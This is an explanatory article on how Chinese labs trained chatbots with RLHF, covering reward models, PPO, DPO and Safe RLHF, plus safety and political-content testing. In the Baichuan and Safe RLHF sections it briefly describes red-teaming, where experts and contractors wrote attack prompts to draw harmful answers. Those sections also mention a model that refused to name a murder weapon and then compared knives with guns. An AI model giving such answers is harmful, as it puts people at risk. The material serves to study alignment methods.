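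PAT's big advantage over PPO is that it needs less compute and memory. The preference model labels the data once, and after that the team trains only one model, whereas PPO keeps four in memory.

### The comparison with PPO

For the comparison, the team trained MOSS-SFT with PPO on the same prompts as PAT, for one pass in batches of 32. It used InstructGPT's clip range of 0.2 and KL coefficient of 0.02, and a peak learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ for both the policy and the critic. Alibaba set the critic's learning rate at five times the policy's. The paper's objective has no term for pre-training text, and the paper does not report whether PPO or PAT damaged other abilities.

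The team then compared the models in pairs on the same 1,200 user prompts. The paper reports that both PPO and PAT beat SFT, and its pie charts divide each comparison into wins, ties and losses. In order of size, the shares were 41.5%, 31.5% and 27.0% for PPO against SFT, and 40.1%, 32.6% and 27.3% for PAT against SFT. PPO therefore led SFT by at most 14.5 percentage points, and PAT led it by at most 12.8. For PAT against PPO, the shares were 35.8%, 33.1% and 31.1%, so neither led by more than 4.7 points.

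Sun and colleagues conclude that PAT performs comparably to their own PPO. But with 1,200 prompts, the margin of error on a gap like this is about 4.6 points either way. The true gap could be zero or as large as 9 points, which would be large compared with the gains over SFT.

The same team also tuned both methods, and it had already chosen PAT. The paper gives one group of PPO settings and does not say how many others the team tried, which matters a great deal with PPO. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) reports trying three well-regarded PPO codebases and more than 20 hyperparameter searches on a chat dataset, and finding PPO unstable throughout. Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026) write in *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that PPO still suffers from "extreme sensitivity to hyperparameters". A mediocre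 PPO result may therefore reflect the settings more than the method. Sun and colleagues submitted their paper five months after other Fudan researchers had published PPO-max, a more stable version of PPO, but their account of the comparison does not mention it.

PPO and PAT also relied on the same preference model. If its scores were unreliable for answers of similar quality, they would have limited both methods, whose results might have differed more with a better preference model.

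The result is still useful to a small group. With this preference model and this amount of tuning, Fudan got about as much from PAT, a round of fine-tuning that takes little compute, as from PPO. But it is only weak evidence that PAT would match a well-tuned PPO run.

### What Fudan released, and the separate MOSS-RLHF project

Outsiders could not easily check any of this. In July 2026, more than three years after the release, the download page, OpenMOSS's *moss-moon-003-sft*, offered the SFT model but still listed the preference model, its data and the final preference-trained model as coming "in the near future". The page describes the final model as having better factuality and safety, but the paper reports no factuality or safety tests of MOSS after PAT.

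The page also describes different preference data than the paper does. It gives about 180,000 conversations instead of 113,000, and the answers came from MOSS-SFT itself. This may be the early approach that the team dropped because the answers were too similar to rank. If so, the preference model announced in April 2023 is not the one that reached 96.6%.

*MOSS-RLHF* is a separate Fudan project, the source of the July 2023 PPO code, and not a version of MOSS trained with RLHF. An announcement on the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin, *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了* (2023), credits the work to Gui Tao and Zhang Qi's group in Fudan's natural language processing laboratory. The project's released models have seven billion parameters and build on LLaMA or a Chinese adaptation of it, not on the 16-billion-parameter MOSS. Five people, including Sun and Qiu, co-wrote both the MOSS paper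 and the project's first study, on PPO.

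## How did Zhipu build RLHF for ChatGLM?

Zhipu did most of its RLHF work after ChatGLM was public. By their own account, the company and its partners at Tsinghua University opened a 130-billion-parameter chatbot for testing on 14 March 2023 and released the much smaller ChatGLM-6B for download the same day. (Fudan's timeline dates the download a day earlier.) The developers soon labelled both models "RLHF", but they didn't explain their method until April 2024, in a paper about later models.

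### What the release claimed

THUDM listed "feedback bootstrap" alongside SFT and RLHF on ChatGLM-6B's download page but didn't define it. It most likely means that a model produced or judged some of the training data, but that is a guess. The English text also says that ChatGLM-6B uses technology similar to ChatGPT's, while the Chinese text in duzx16's *Update README* says that it uses the same technology as ChatGLM, the larger model in the same family.

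Zhipu may have claimed less for the larger model than for the small one at launch. *ChatGLM 系列* (鹤啸九天, 2023), a Chinese blogger's notes that appear to copy parts of the launch text, describes the 130-billion-parameter model as aligned through "supervised fine-tuning and other techniques", but names RLHF for the small model. The blogger's timeline lists supervised fine-tuning and RLHF for both models, however, so the difference in wording may mean little. The notes also list the small model's known faults, including confusion about its own identity and answers in English that contradicted its answers in Chinese.

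The developers described the two models the same way in their talks. Dong (2023), in *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试*, slides from a Tsinghua talk in May, labelled both "SFT + RLHF" and conceded that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown that the group's research was a generation behind. Tang (2023), in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, used the same label at a conference late that year. He complained that the techniques behind GPT had become secret and presented ChatGLM as a step towards revealing them, but his slides don't describe an RLHF method either.

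A later history by the developers suggests that RLHF played a small part at first. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM*, write that ChatGPT prompted them to create questions and answers from scratch for SFT, "while also starting to examine how to effectively apply RLHF". The developers wrote most of these first examples themselves. They describe ChatGLM-6B's pre-training as "supplemented mostly by SFT". "Mostly" allows for some RLHF, so the release statement could still be true. But the group was only starting to examine RLHF, so RLHF probably contributed little to the quality of its first model.

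### Choosing prompts and collecting comparisons

In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe the pipeline behind Zhipu's public website and phone apps. They tested it on the third generation of the six-billion-parameter model and on a 32-billion-parameter model. They noted that almost all the open work on PPO had used small models or updated only a small share of the parameters.

The team first sorted prompts by what the user wanted and made sure each category had enough prompts. A classifier then judged whether each prompt had a clear purpose and made sense, and whether a model could answer it. A request to plan a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget under 5,000 passes all three tests. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" fails because it makes no sense as a request, and a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number fails because no model could know it.

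This makes the annotators' job easier, but it has a drawback that Hou and colleagues don't discuss. The right reply to the lottery question is that nobody can know. If the reward model's training data includes few such questions, the model has few examples from which to learn to reward that reply.

Annotators compared two answers to each prompt and chose the better one. The team instructed them to consider helpfulness, including accuracy, logic and meeting every part of the request, and safety, including avoiding content that might cause controversy. Bad grammar and mixing English into Chinese sentences counted against helpfulness. The team threw out ties, as well as cycles in which answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

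Zhipu trained the reward model on 221,866 comparisons, more than Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant but less than a tenth of InternLM2's largest set. The conversations averaged 2.4 turns and the answers 268 tokens. Hou and colleagues write in one place that ChatGLM's SFT model produced both answers in each pair, and in another that they used various chat models. The difference matters because a reward model that compares answers from several models may learn just to recognise the strongest one, as may have happened with MOSS.

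### Two repairs to the reward model

The team initialized the reward model from the SFT model and trained it with the same loss as InstructGPT's. People tend to prefer longer, neatly structured answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length and ignore content. To prevent this, the team grouped answer pairs by their difference in length, then balanced each group so that the longer answer was preferred in half the pairs.

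Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the two answers differ in length by 100 to 120 tokens, and the longer answer won in 700 of them. One way to balance this group is to discard 400 of those 700 pairs and keep all 300 in which the shorter answer won. In the remaining 600, knowing which answer is longer does not help to predict the winner. Each group has to cover a narrow range of length differences, because in a group covering 0 to 500 tokens, the longer answer could win most of the pairs with large differences and lose most of those with small ones, even after balancing.

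The second problem was that the reward model's scores swung widely during training. The standard loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so nothing holds the scores themselves in place. The team added a penalty on their squares:

penalty = r_w² + r_l²

If the preferred answer's score, r_w, is 101.5 and the other's, r_l, is 100.5, the preference is the same as with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, but the penalty is 20,402.5 instead of 0.5. Training therefore settles on scores around zero. The penalty also pulls the two scores towards each other, so too much weight on it would make the preferences the reward model learns less distinct. Hou and colleagues don't report the weight they used.

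### The reference reward

Before starting PPO, the team had the model write several answers to each prompt, scored them, and dropped the prompt if the scores varied too little. When four answers score 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.1, the scores give PPO almost no basis for making any of them more likely than the others.

Similar scores can also mean that the reward model fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Hou and colleagues found their reward model weak at mathematics and logic, so this filter may have removed many of the prompts that would have been most useful for training the policy. They don't report how many prompts of each kind remained.

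A harder problem, which Fudan's PAT shared, was that scores were not comparable between prompts. A score of 2 might be excellent for a mathematics question and ordinary for a poem. Zhipu's solution was to generate one reference answer, y_ref, for every prompt before training and to reward the policy only for beating it:

reward = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Suppose the reference poem scores 2.0 and the policy's poem scores 2.2, while on a mathematics question the reference answer scores −1.0 and the policy's answer scores −0.2. The poem has a much higher raw score. Subtracting the reference scores gives the poem 0.2 and the mathematics answer 0.8, because the policy improved more on the mathematics question. The team then subtracts the KL penalty as usual. This method requires little extra computation, since the team generates and scores each reference answer only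 once, and it doesn't require a fifth model in memory.

The subtraction lowers the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change which answer is best. It mainly makes the critic easier to train. With raw scores, the critic has to learn that poems usually earn about 2.0 and mathematics answers about −1.0. A perfect critic would predict these differences, so the advantages would be the same with or without a reference answer. But if a new critic predicts zero for everything, even a mediocre poem gets a large positive advantage, and PPO reinforces all its tokens.

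With the reference reward, the policy's first answers score close to zero on average because they come from almost the same model as the reference answers. Alibaba and Shanghai AI Laboratory dealt with the untrained critic by training it alone for 50 steps. Fudan's PPO-max combines several other settings, and some later methods remove the critic. Hou and colleagues found training stable enough without rescaling rewards or advantages. They ran PPO for 600 to 800 iterations with a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ for both the policy and the critic.

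The experimental evidence for the reference reward is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Hou and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model with and without it, using the same settings, and tracked the reward and the estimated KL divergence. The reward improved similarly in both runs, though they credit the reference reward with a steadier start. They also write that the KL divergence grew much less without the reference reward, so that run stayed closer to the SFT model, "as expected".

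Taken literally, that sentence counts against the reference reward, because the run without it improved about as much while drifting less. The words "as expected" suggest that the two runs may be swapped in the sentence. Even if so, PPO evidently worked without the reference reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a model of this size needs it. The paper also doesn't compare the quality of the two finished models' answers.

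### Forgetting its own name

RLHF also undid some of what the model had learned in SFT. When asked who it was, the SFT model said it was ChatGLM, but the RLHF model said it was "an AI assistant". The RLHF model also produced invalid JSON. JSON is a strict text format that other programs read, so one missing bracket can make the whole output unusable. Hou and colleagues suspected that the data for the two stages differed too much, or that the reward model missed such small details.

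The KL penalty gives little protection here, because changing a name takes only a few tokens. If the SFT model's answer is "an AI assistant" 5% of the time and the policy's is 95% of the time, the policy is 19 times as likely to give this answer, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.9. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is only about 0.06, so a reward model that scores the vaguer answer slightly higher could easily outweigh it.

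The team's fix was to continue a little SFT during PPO. Each training step also included human-written answers for particular tasks:

loss = L_RL − α · Σ log π(y|x)

L_RL is the loss from reinforcement learning, the sum runs over the human-written examples, and α sets the weight of that sum. If the policy gives the answer "I am ChatGLM" a probability of 95%, that example adds 0.05 to the sum before weighting. If the probability falls to 5%, the example adds 3.0, which creates a strong training signal to raise the probability again.

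OpenAI's PPO-ptx follows the same principle but uses a large amount of ordinary pre-training text. Zhipu needed only a few examples, which suits a group that has no access to the original pre-training text, but developers have to know what the model is forgetting before they can write them. Hou and colleagues don't report how often the model got its name or its JSON wrong, before or after the fix.

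### Why most of the time goes on writing answers

PPO on the 32-billion-parameter model needed at least 8 or 16 servers, each with eight A100 processors, for two to three days. That is roughly 3,000 to 9,000 processor-hours, or at most about 5% of what Fudan used to pre-train MOSS. The figure is for one run and doesn't include annotation or any failed attempts.

Generating answers usually takes more than 80% of the training time. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token needs a pass through the whole network, so a 380-token answer takes 380 passes in sequence. To calculate the update afterward, the model can process all the tokens in a single pass. If generation takes 80% of the time, doubling its speed cuts the total by 40%, while doubling the speed of everything else cuts it by only 10%.

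This also affected how the team divided the model among processors. In pre-training and SFT, Zhipu combined three methods. Data parallelism gives different examples to different groups of processors, tensor parallelism splits each layer's calculations between processors, and pipeline parallelism places different layers on different processors. Pipelines work well when there is a long queue of examples. During generation, however, the first layer can't start on the next token until the last layer has finished the current one, so many processors sit idle. The team therefore used only data and tensor parallelism for PPO.

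Zhipu also tried DPO, which trains on pairs of finished answers instead of generating new ones during training. It needs no critic and can use all three kinds of parallelism. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, but replaces each answer's score with a measure of how much more likely the answer has become since SFT. DPO doesn't require a reward model, but Zhipu kept one to choose better and worse answers, so that it could make new training pairs without paying for more annotation. Hou and colleagues still expected PPO to do better, because it learns from the policy's latest answers instead of a fixed collection.

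### Results

The team tested the models on AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended questions in Chinese. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10 using a reference answer. The category scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| AlignBench | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 6 billion parameters | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| Overall, 32 billion parameters | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |
| Open questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 |
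| Logical reasoning | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 |
| Role-play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 |
| Fundamental language | 6.53 | 6.87 | 7.06 |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Advanced Chinese | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 |

PPO and DPO both beat SFT overall at both model sizes, but PPO's lead over DPO was much less convincing. At 32 billion parameters, PPO led by 0.07 points. DPO scored higher in four categories, PPO scored higher in three, and they tied in one. That is a small gain for a company that has to pay for the processors, given how much more complicated PPO is.

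Hou and colleagues conclude that their reward model suits creative tasks but does poorly on reasoning. The AlignBench scores only partly support this conclusion. PPO did not improve the mathematics score, but it raised the logical reasoning score by 0.60 points, more than the 0.47 it added to writing.

Human judges gave PPO clearer support. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model's answers before and after PPO on 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight areas, with two people judging each instruction. PPO won 30% of the comparisons, lost 15% and tied 55%. It won twice as often as it lost, and the "15% more wins" in the abstract is the gap of 15 percentage points. The team allowed ties freely so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

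The lead was 32 points in creative writing, 26 in role-play and 22 in knowledge, but only 4 in logic and 2 in mathematics. With 400 instructions, the overall margin of error is about 6 points, so the overall lead is probably not due to chance. The figures for single areas are less reliable, because each had 50 instructions and a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The 2-point lead in mathematics amounts to one question. The lead in programming was 16 points, but most of the questions were practical, such as how to set up software on Linux. Zhipu reports that its reward model still has trouble finding errors in code.

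These gains came from a reward model that was often wrong. The 32-billion-parameter reward model agreed with carefully checked human choices 65% of the time, and the smaller one 59%, where guessing would give 50%. InstructGPT's reward model had done somewhat better, on different data. A weak reward model can still help if its mistakes are random, because correct judgements outweigh wrong ones over many answers. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, since PPO will learn them. The low accuracy may also be partly a result of the length balancing, which made length less useful for predicting human choices. Hou and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed with each other, so it is hard to know how much better any reward model could have done.

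### Better answers, or just longer ones?

A bias toward longer answers is the most obvious systematic mistake to look for. The 32-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 306 tokens after SFT to 380 after PPO and 411 after DPO, increases of 24% and 34%. GPT-4 tends to score longer answers higher, and Hou and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the improvement in creative writing. People may also prefer longer answers, which was why the pairs were balanced, but the balancing evidently did not stop the answers from growing.

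The best evidence in ChatGLM-RLHF that PPO's gains didn't come only from longer answers is the result for the six-billion-parameter model, though the paper doesn't point this out. ChatGLM-RLHF states that every model's answers became longer than the SFT model's, but its figures show that PPO shortened this model's answers from 255 tokens to 237. The model's AlignBench score still rose from 4.58 to 4.90, so greater length can't explain that gain. DPO lengthened the same model's answers to 428 tokens and scored lower than PPO. This evidence is limited to one model and one automatic judge.

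It is much harder to tell which of Zhipu's repairs were responsible for the results. The paper compares training with and without only one of them, the reference reward, and the outcome was ambiguous. It has no such comparison for the length balancing, the squared-score penalty, the removal of prompts with similar scores or the added SFT examples. These four are sensible responses to problems the team saw, and another group could reasonably try them. But the results are for all the repairs together, and some may have contributed nothing.

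Zhipu eventually gave RLHF a limited role. Zeng and colleagues write that SFT largely aligns GLM-4, launched in January 2024, and that RLHF then helps with refusals, safety, answers that mix two languages and coherence over several turns. They also found that real human prompts and conversations, rather than model-written answers, were vital for SFT, which is the opposite of how Fudan trained MOSS. To reduce the need for human comparisons, Zhipu also developed Self-Contrast, in which the model generates large numbers of bad answers for its own training.

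## How did Baichuan and Peking University train for helpfulness and safety?

Baichuan trained its second generation of chat models with PPO, using one reward model to score helpfulness and safety together. Seven co-authors of its September 2023 report were at Peking University, and six of them were also developing a different approach, Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF uses one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, and adjusts the balance between the two scores during training. Baichuan's report doesn't mention Safe RLHF, although it cites the same group's dataset.

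### Baichuan 2's reward model and PPO run

Baichuan released two chat models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. It collected more than 100,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Labellers annotated them for helpfulness and harmlessness, using principles similar to Anthropic's for Claude. A senior annotator checked a sample from each batch and rejected batches that did not meet the standard.

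To train the reward model, the team sorted prompts into 6 broad categories, then divided those into 30 and finally more than 200, to cover every kind of request with enough variety in each. Baichuan 2 models of different sizes wrote the answers, some after SFT and some after PPO. According to *Baichuan 2*, answers from open datasets and other companies' models did not make the reward model more accurate. This is plausible, because during PPO the reward model scores only Baichuan's own answers. For MOSS, by contrast, Fudan had taken five of every six answers from OpenAI's models.

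Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. The reward model, trained with InstructGPT's loss, was much more accurate when the difference was large.

| Annotators' view of the preferred answer | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 54.5% |
| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Significantly better | 81.5% |

PPO compares answers from a single policy, which are often close in quality, so much of the time the reward model is probably judging pairs like those in the top rows of this table. Accuracy is low there partly because annotators' choices are nearly random when they are unsure. The report gives neither an overall accuracy nor the number of comparisons, so it is hard to rank this reward model against Alibaba's or Zhipu's.

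The team trained the critic for 20 steps before PPO began updating the policy, compared with 50 at Alibaba and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It set the clip range to 0.1, half of InstructGPT's. It used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ for both the policy and the critic, five times what Alibaba and Zhipu used for the policy. The tighter clip may partly offset the higher learning rate.

The KL coefficient fell from 0.2 to 0.005 during the run, so the policy had to stay close to the SFT model early on and could move much more freely later. Training lasted 350 iterations, but the report gives no batch size for PPO, so the number of answers can't be calculated.

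None of Baichuan's published results separates the effect of PPO from that of SFT. The exam, mathematics and code scores are for the base models, before either stage. In one chart, the chat models score much better on harmlessness after safety training, with little change in helpfulness, but that training included new data and DPO as well as PPO. The remaining safety test compares Baichuan's finished models with other developers' models. Baichuan released many pre-training checkpoints for researchers to study, but in its report it did not announce an SFT-only version, which they would need to measure the effect of PPO.

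### Judging helpfulness and harm separately

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate recipe is very helpful to that person but also very harmful, while a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. An annotator who has to pick the better answer overall must decide how much helpfulness and harmlessness each matter, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

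Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, therefore asked annotators for two rankings. They took prompts mostly from Anthropic's public collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and had Alpaca-7B write several answers to each. Annotators first checked every question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and animal abuse, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. A dangerous question could still be part of a safe pair if the answer removed the danger.

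The annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. For the helpfulness ranking, they had to ignore law and morality, so a more practical plan for a crime ranked higher. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one.

The group tested roughly 200 candidates and hired about 70 as annotators through a contractor, paying an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour when Beijing's minimum wage was $3.55. At first the annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in one step, and the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. People disagreed about whether a false answer was also a harmful one, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control. Splitting the safety judgement into 14 yes-or-no questions helped a lot, and over two months agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70%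 to around 90%.

The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, because several people labelled most of the pairs. It also has 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. The data is in English, which limited its direct use for a Chinese chatbot.

### How Safe RLHF limits harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two scoring models on labels of this kind. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings with the usual loss. The second model, called the cost model, learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels:

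loss = −log σ(c_w − c_l) − log σ(s_w · c_w) − log σ(s_l · c_l)

Here c_w is the cost of the more harmful answer and c_l that of the less harmful one. Each s is +1 if annotators labelled that answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term ranks the two answers, as in an ordinary reward model. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

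If the cost model scores a harmful answer at 2 and a safe one at −1, the three terms of its loss are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both scores would not change an ordinary reward model's loss, but here it raises the loss to 2.18, because the safe answer's score is now 2, on the harmful side of zero. Zero is therefore a fixed border between safe and harmful, and training can set a limit relative to it.

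Ideally no answer would ever cost more than zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise average r(x, y), subject to average c(x, y) ≤ threshold

To enforce the limit, they subtracted the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a number, λ. When the policy breaks the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the policy is well within it, λ falls:

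ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − threshold)

In the third round of training, λ started at 1, its learning rate α was 0.04 and the threshold was −3. If the average cost is −1, the average answer counts as safe because its cost is below zero, but it is still 2 above the threshold. ln λ therefore rises from 0 to 0.08, and λ becomes 1.083. The policy update divides everything by 1 + λ, so safety's share of the weight rises from 50% to 52%. If the average cost stayed at −1 for ten updates, λ would reach about 4 and safety would have 80% of the weight. Once the average cost dropped below −3, λ would start to fall and helpfulness would regain some weight.

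The method takes more memory than ordinary PPO because it uses six models instead of four. It adds a cost model and a second critic, which is needed to estimate a separate advantage for cost. The group also lacked LLaMA's pre-training text, which would have helped protect the model's other abilities, so it used Alpaca's SFT examples instead.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers. If 90 answers have a cost of −5 each and 10 have a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace this constraint. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. A third method, SafeDPO, keeps the aim of safety-constrained RLHF but trains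 with supervised learning.

### What three rounds achieved

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times, starting from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B. In each round, the latest model wrote new answers for the annotators to judge. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. The first-round model, for example, refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then compared knives with guns.

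The share of harmful answers on the group's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the group converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The final model gained 364 points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means beating Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

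These improvements are large, but Alpaca was easy to improve on because it had only been through SFT on general instructions. The test prompts covered the same 14 categories as the training labels, and some came from the researchers' own attacks. The project's own crowdworkers decided which answers were harmful. The 2.45% figure therefore shows that the model learned this group's idea of harm very well in single-turn conversations, but it is less informative about new kinds of attack.

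The cost model also became less reliable after the first round. It correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe in round one, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. Obviously unsafe answers had probably become rarer by then, leaving borderline answers that are harder to classify.

The BeaverTails experiments test more directly whether separating helpfulness from safety caused the improvement. Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in several ways and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model with the original.

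| Training method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Same algorithm, with cost taken from the most alarmed of 14 harm classifiers | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| PPO on a single overall ranking | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| PPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Safe RLHF beat PPO trained on a single ranking by about 20 points for helpfulness and 14 for harmlessness, a lead large enough to take seriously even though the test used one small model and an automatic judge. Baichuan's single reward model resembles the weaker design, but the resemblance may be superficial. Baichuan's report says only that the reward model "integrates" the two objectives, so the company could have collected separate labels and combined the scores afterwards. The report doesn't explain why Baichuan used a single reward model, though running four models instead of six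 would have been a practical reason.

Dai and colleagues also argue that annotators find it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately. In their study, annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when giving one overall preference. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, however, agreement on the separate rankings was 62.4% and 60.9%, about the same as for the single preference in the first study. The sets of answers differ, so this doesn't refute the claim, but the advantage may be smaller than the first study suggests.

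The evidence for changing λ during training is weaker. The group tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, while weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. In principle, fixing the weight at the value where λ settles should give much the same trade-off, so the main benefit may be that developers don't have to find that value through repeated PPO runs.

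### Baichuan's attack prompts and safety test

Baichuan started its safety work in pre-training. The team filtered out violent, pornographic and hateful text. It also selected several million Chinese and English web pages from hundreds of sites representing what it calls "positive value domains", such as policy, law and traditional virtues, and made the model more likely to see these pages during training.

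After pre-training, ten experts with internet security backgrounds wrote the first attack prompts, covering six types of attack and more than 100 categories of safety values. The team wrote answers using relevant passages from the pre-training data, producing about 1,000 examples. The experts then guided 50 contractors in attacking a model trained on those examples, and the contractors produced 200,000 more prompts. The team generated answers to these prompts at several levels of safety. It used DPO to fix specific weaknesses with a small amount of labelled data, and then ran PPO.

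To test the result, the team built its own set of prompts, inspired by BeaverTails. Annotators wrote 1,400 prompts, and the team used model-written variations to expand the set to 70,000, divided equally among seven categories. The last column of the table below averages the six categories other than sensitive topics.

| Chat model | Sensitive topics | Other six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2, 13 billion parameters | 87.1% | 99.1% |
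| Baichuan 2, 7 billion parameters | 78.2% | 98.1% |
| ChatGLM2, 6 billion parameters | 61.8% | 98.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 53.4% | 98.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 97.3% |

On safety, Baichuan's larger model led Meta's Llama 2 of the same size by 33.7 points on sensitive topics and by 0.4 points apart from them. Almost all of its advantage therefore depends on what Baichuan counted as sensitive and which answers it counted as safe.

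### What counted as a sensitive topic

The report's appendix describes the category as something broader and vaguer than subjects the Chinese government censors. It lists racial hatred, international political issues, legal loopholes and relationships between humans and AI, followed by "etc." The three sample prompts ask for a list of zombie biological weapons, whether the model supports hegemonism, and whether humans or AI are smarter. Only hegemonism, a standard term in Chinese foreign policy for one power's domination of others, is clearly political. Neither the list nor the samples mention Chinese domestic politics, but the category has 10,000 prompts, so others might.

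The report also doesn't explain who or what judged the answers, or what rules they used. A safe reply to the question about hegemonism might be a condemnation, a neutral account or a refusal. Llama 2 could have scored badly because it gave opinions, because its Chinese was weak, or because its answers differed from the ones Baichuan wanted. Baichuan may also have trained its own models on similar prompts.

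Other Chinese tests used the same label for different things. In *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, a Tsinghua University study unrelated to MOSS, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) defined sensitive topics as controversial ones, "especially on politics". In their example, a chatbot's reply about Ukraine is unsafe because it takes a side. A user asks whether continued American military aid would intensify the war, and the chatbot begins to explain why it would.

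On that category, the six-billion-parameter ChatGLM scored 93.9% and ChatGPT 90.0%, although ChatGPT did better overall. The difference is about nine answers on the public part of the test. The test used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, to judge whether answers were safe, so ChatGLM's lead is poor evidence that it had learned a Chinese political line.

*CValues* (2023), another Chinese test, gives LGBT issues and women's rights as its examples of sensitive topics. In October 2024, *ChineseSafe* still described political sensitivity as almost absent from Chinese safety tests and added it as a new category. That claim is slightly too strong, given the Tsinghua definition, but it is another reason not to read Baichuan's 87.1% as a measure of political censorship.

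### The 2023 rules and political content in the training data

Baichuan nevertheless had a legal reason to train for political content. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August, the month before Baichuan 2 appeared. They require services offered to the public to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's list of national, social and personal values. They also forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

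Zhang (2023) reported in *China's New AI Regulations* that the April draft required generated content itself to "embody" those values. The final text places the duty on those who provide and use the services. China has no single comprehensive AI law, but *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, still lists the measures among the country's AI rules.

Under the measures, a provider that uses people to label data during development must write clear labelling rules that meet the measures' requirements, train the labellers and check samples of their work. The term RLHF doesn't appear in the measures, but comparing answers would seem to count as labelling. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it and correct the model, including through further training. Services able to influence public opinion also need a security assessment. University research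 is exempt as long as the university doesn't offer the model to the public, so the measures did not apply to Safe RLHF in the way they applied to a public chatbot.

The clearest evidence of political content in any of these groups' RLHF data comes from Peking University's BeaverTails dataset. One of its 14 harm categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", and the labelling guide mentions comments on the US President and the Chinese government. Annotators were to label neutral, two-sided answers as safe and strong opinions as unsafe, except on settled moral questions such as whether Hitler was bad. The guide's entry on violence and incitement also lists encouraging users to take part in demonstrations as unsafe, alongside arson and rape.

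If annotators followed these instructions, they labeled answers that encouraged someone to join a protest as harmful. The cost model then learned to give such answers a positive cost, and PPO made the language model less likely to produce them. Ji and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Most of their prompts came from an American company's collection, so probably few concerned Chinese domestic politics.

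Baichuan's safety data very likely contained some political prompts, because the company trained its models on extra pages about policy and law and collected attack prompts in more than 100 unpublished categories, and its models scored well on a test that included international politics. This evidence doesn't show which answers the annotators preferred, or whether PPO taught the model to avoid criticizing the Chinese government. Baichuan 2 doesn't mention the interim measures or socialist values.

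*Adversarial Alignment* (2026) is much more explicit and prints the prompts used to generate its training material. One model writes provocative questions about Chinese politics, and a second is instructed to follow core socialist values and always keep to the Chinese position when answering them. Nothing comparable is public for the 2023 models, which may not have used the same method.

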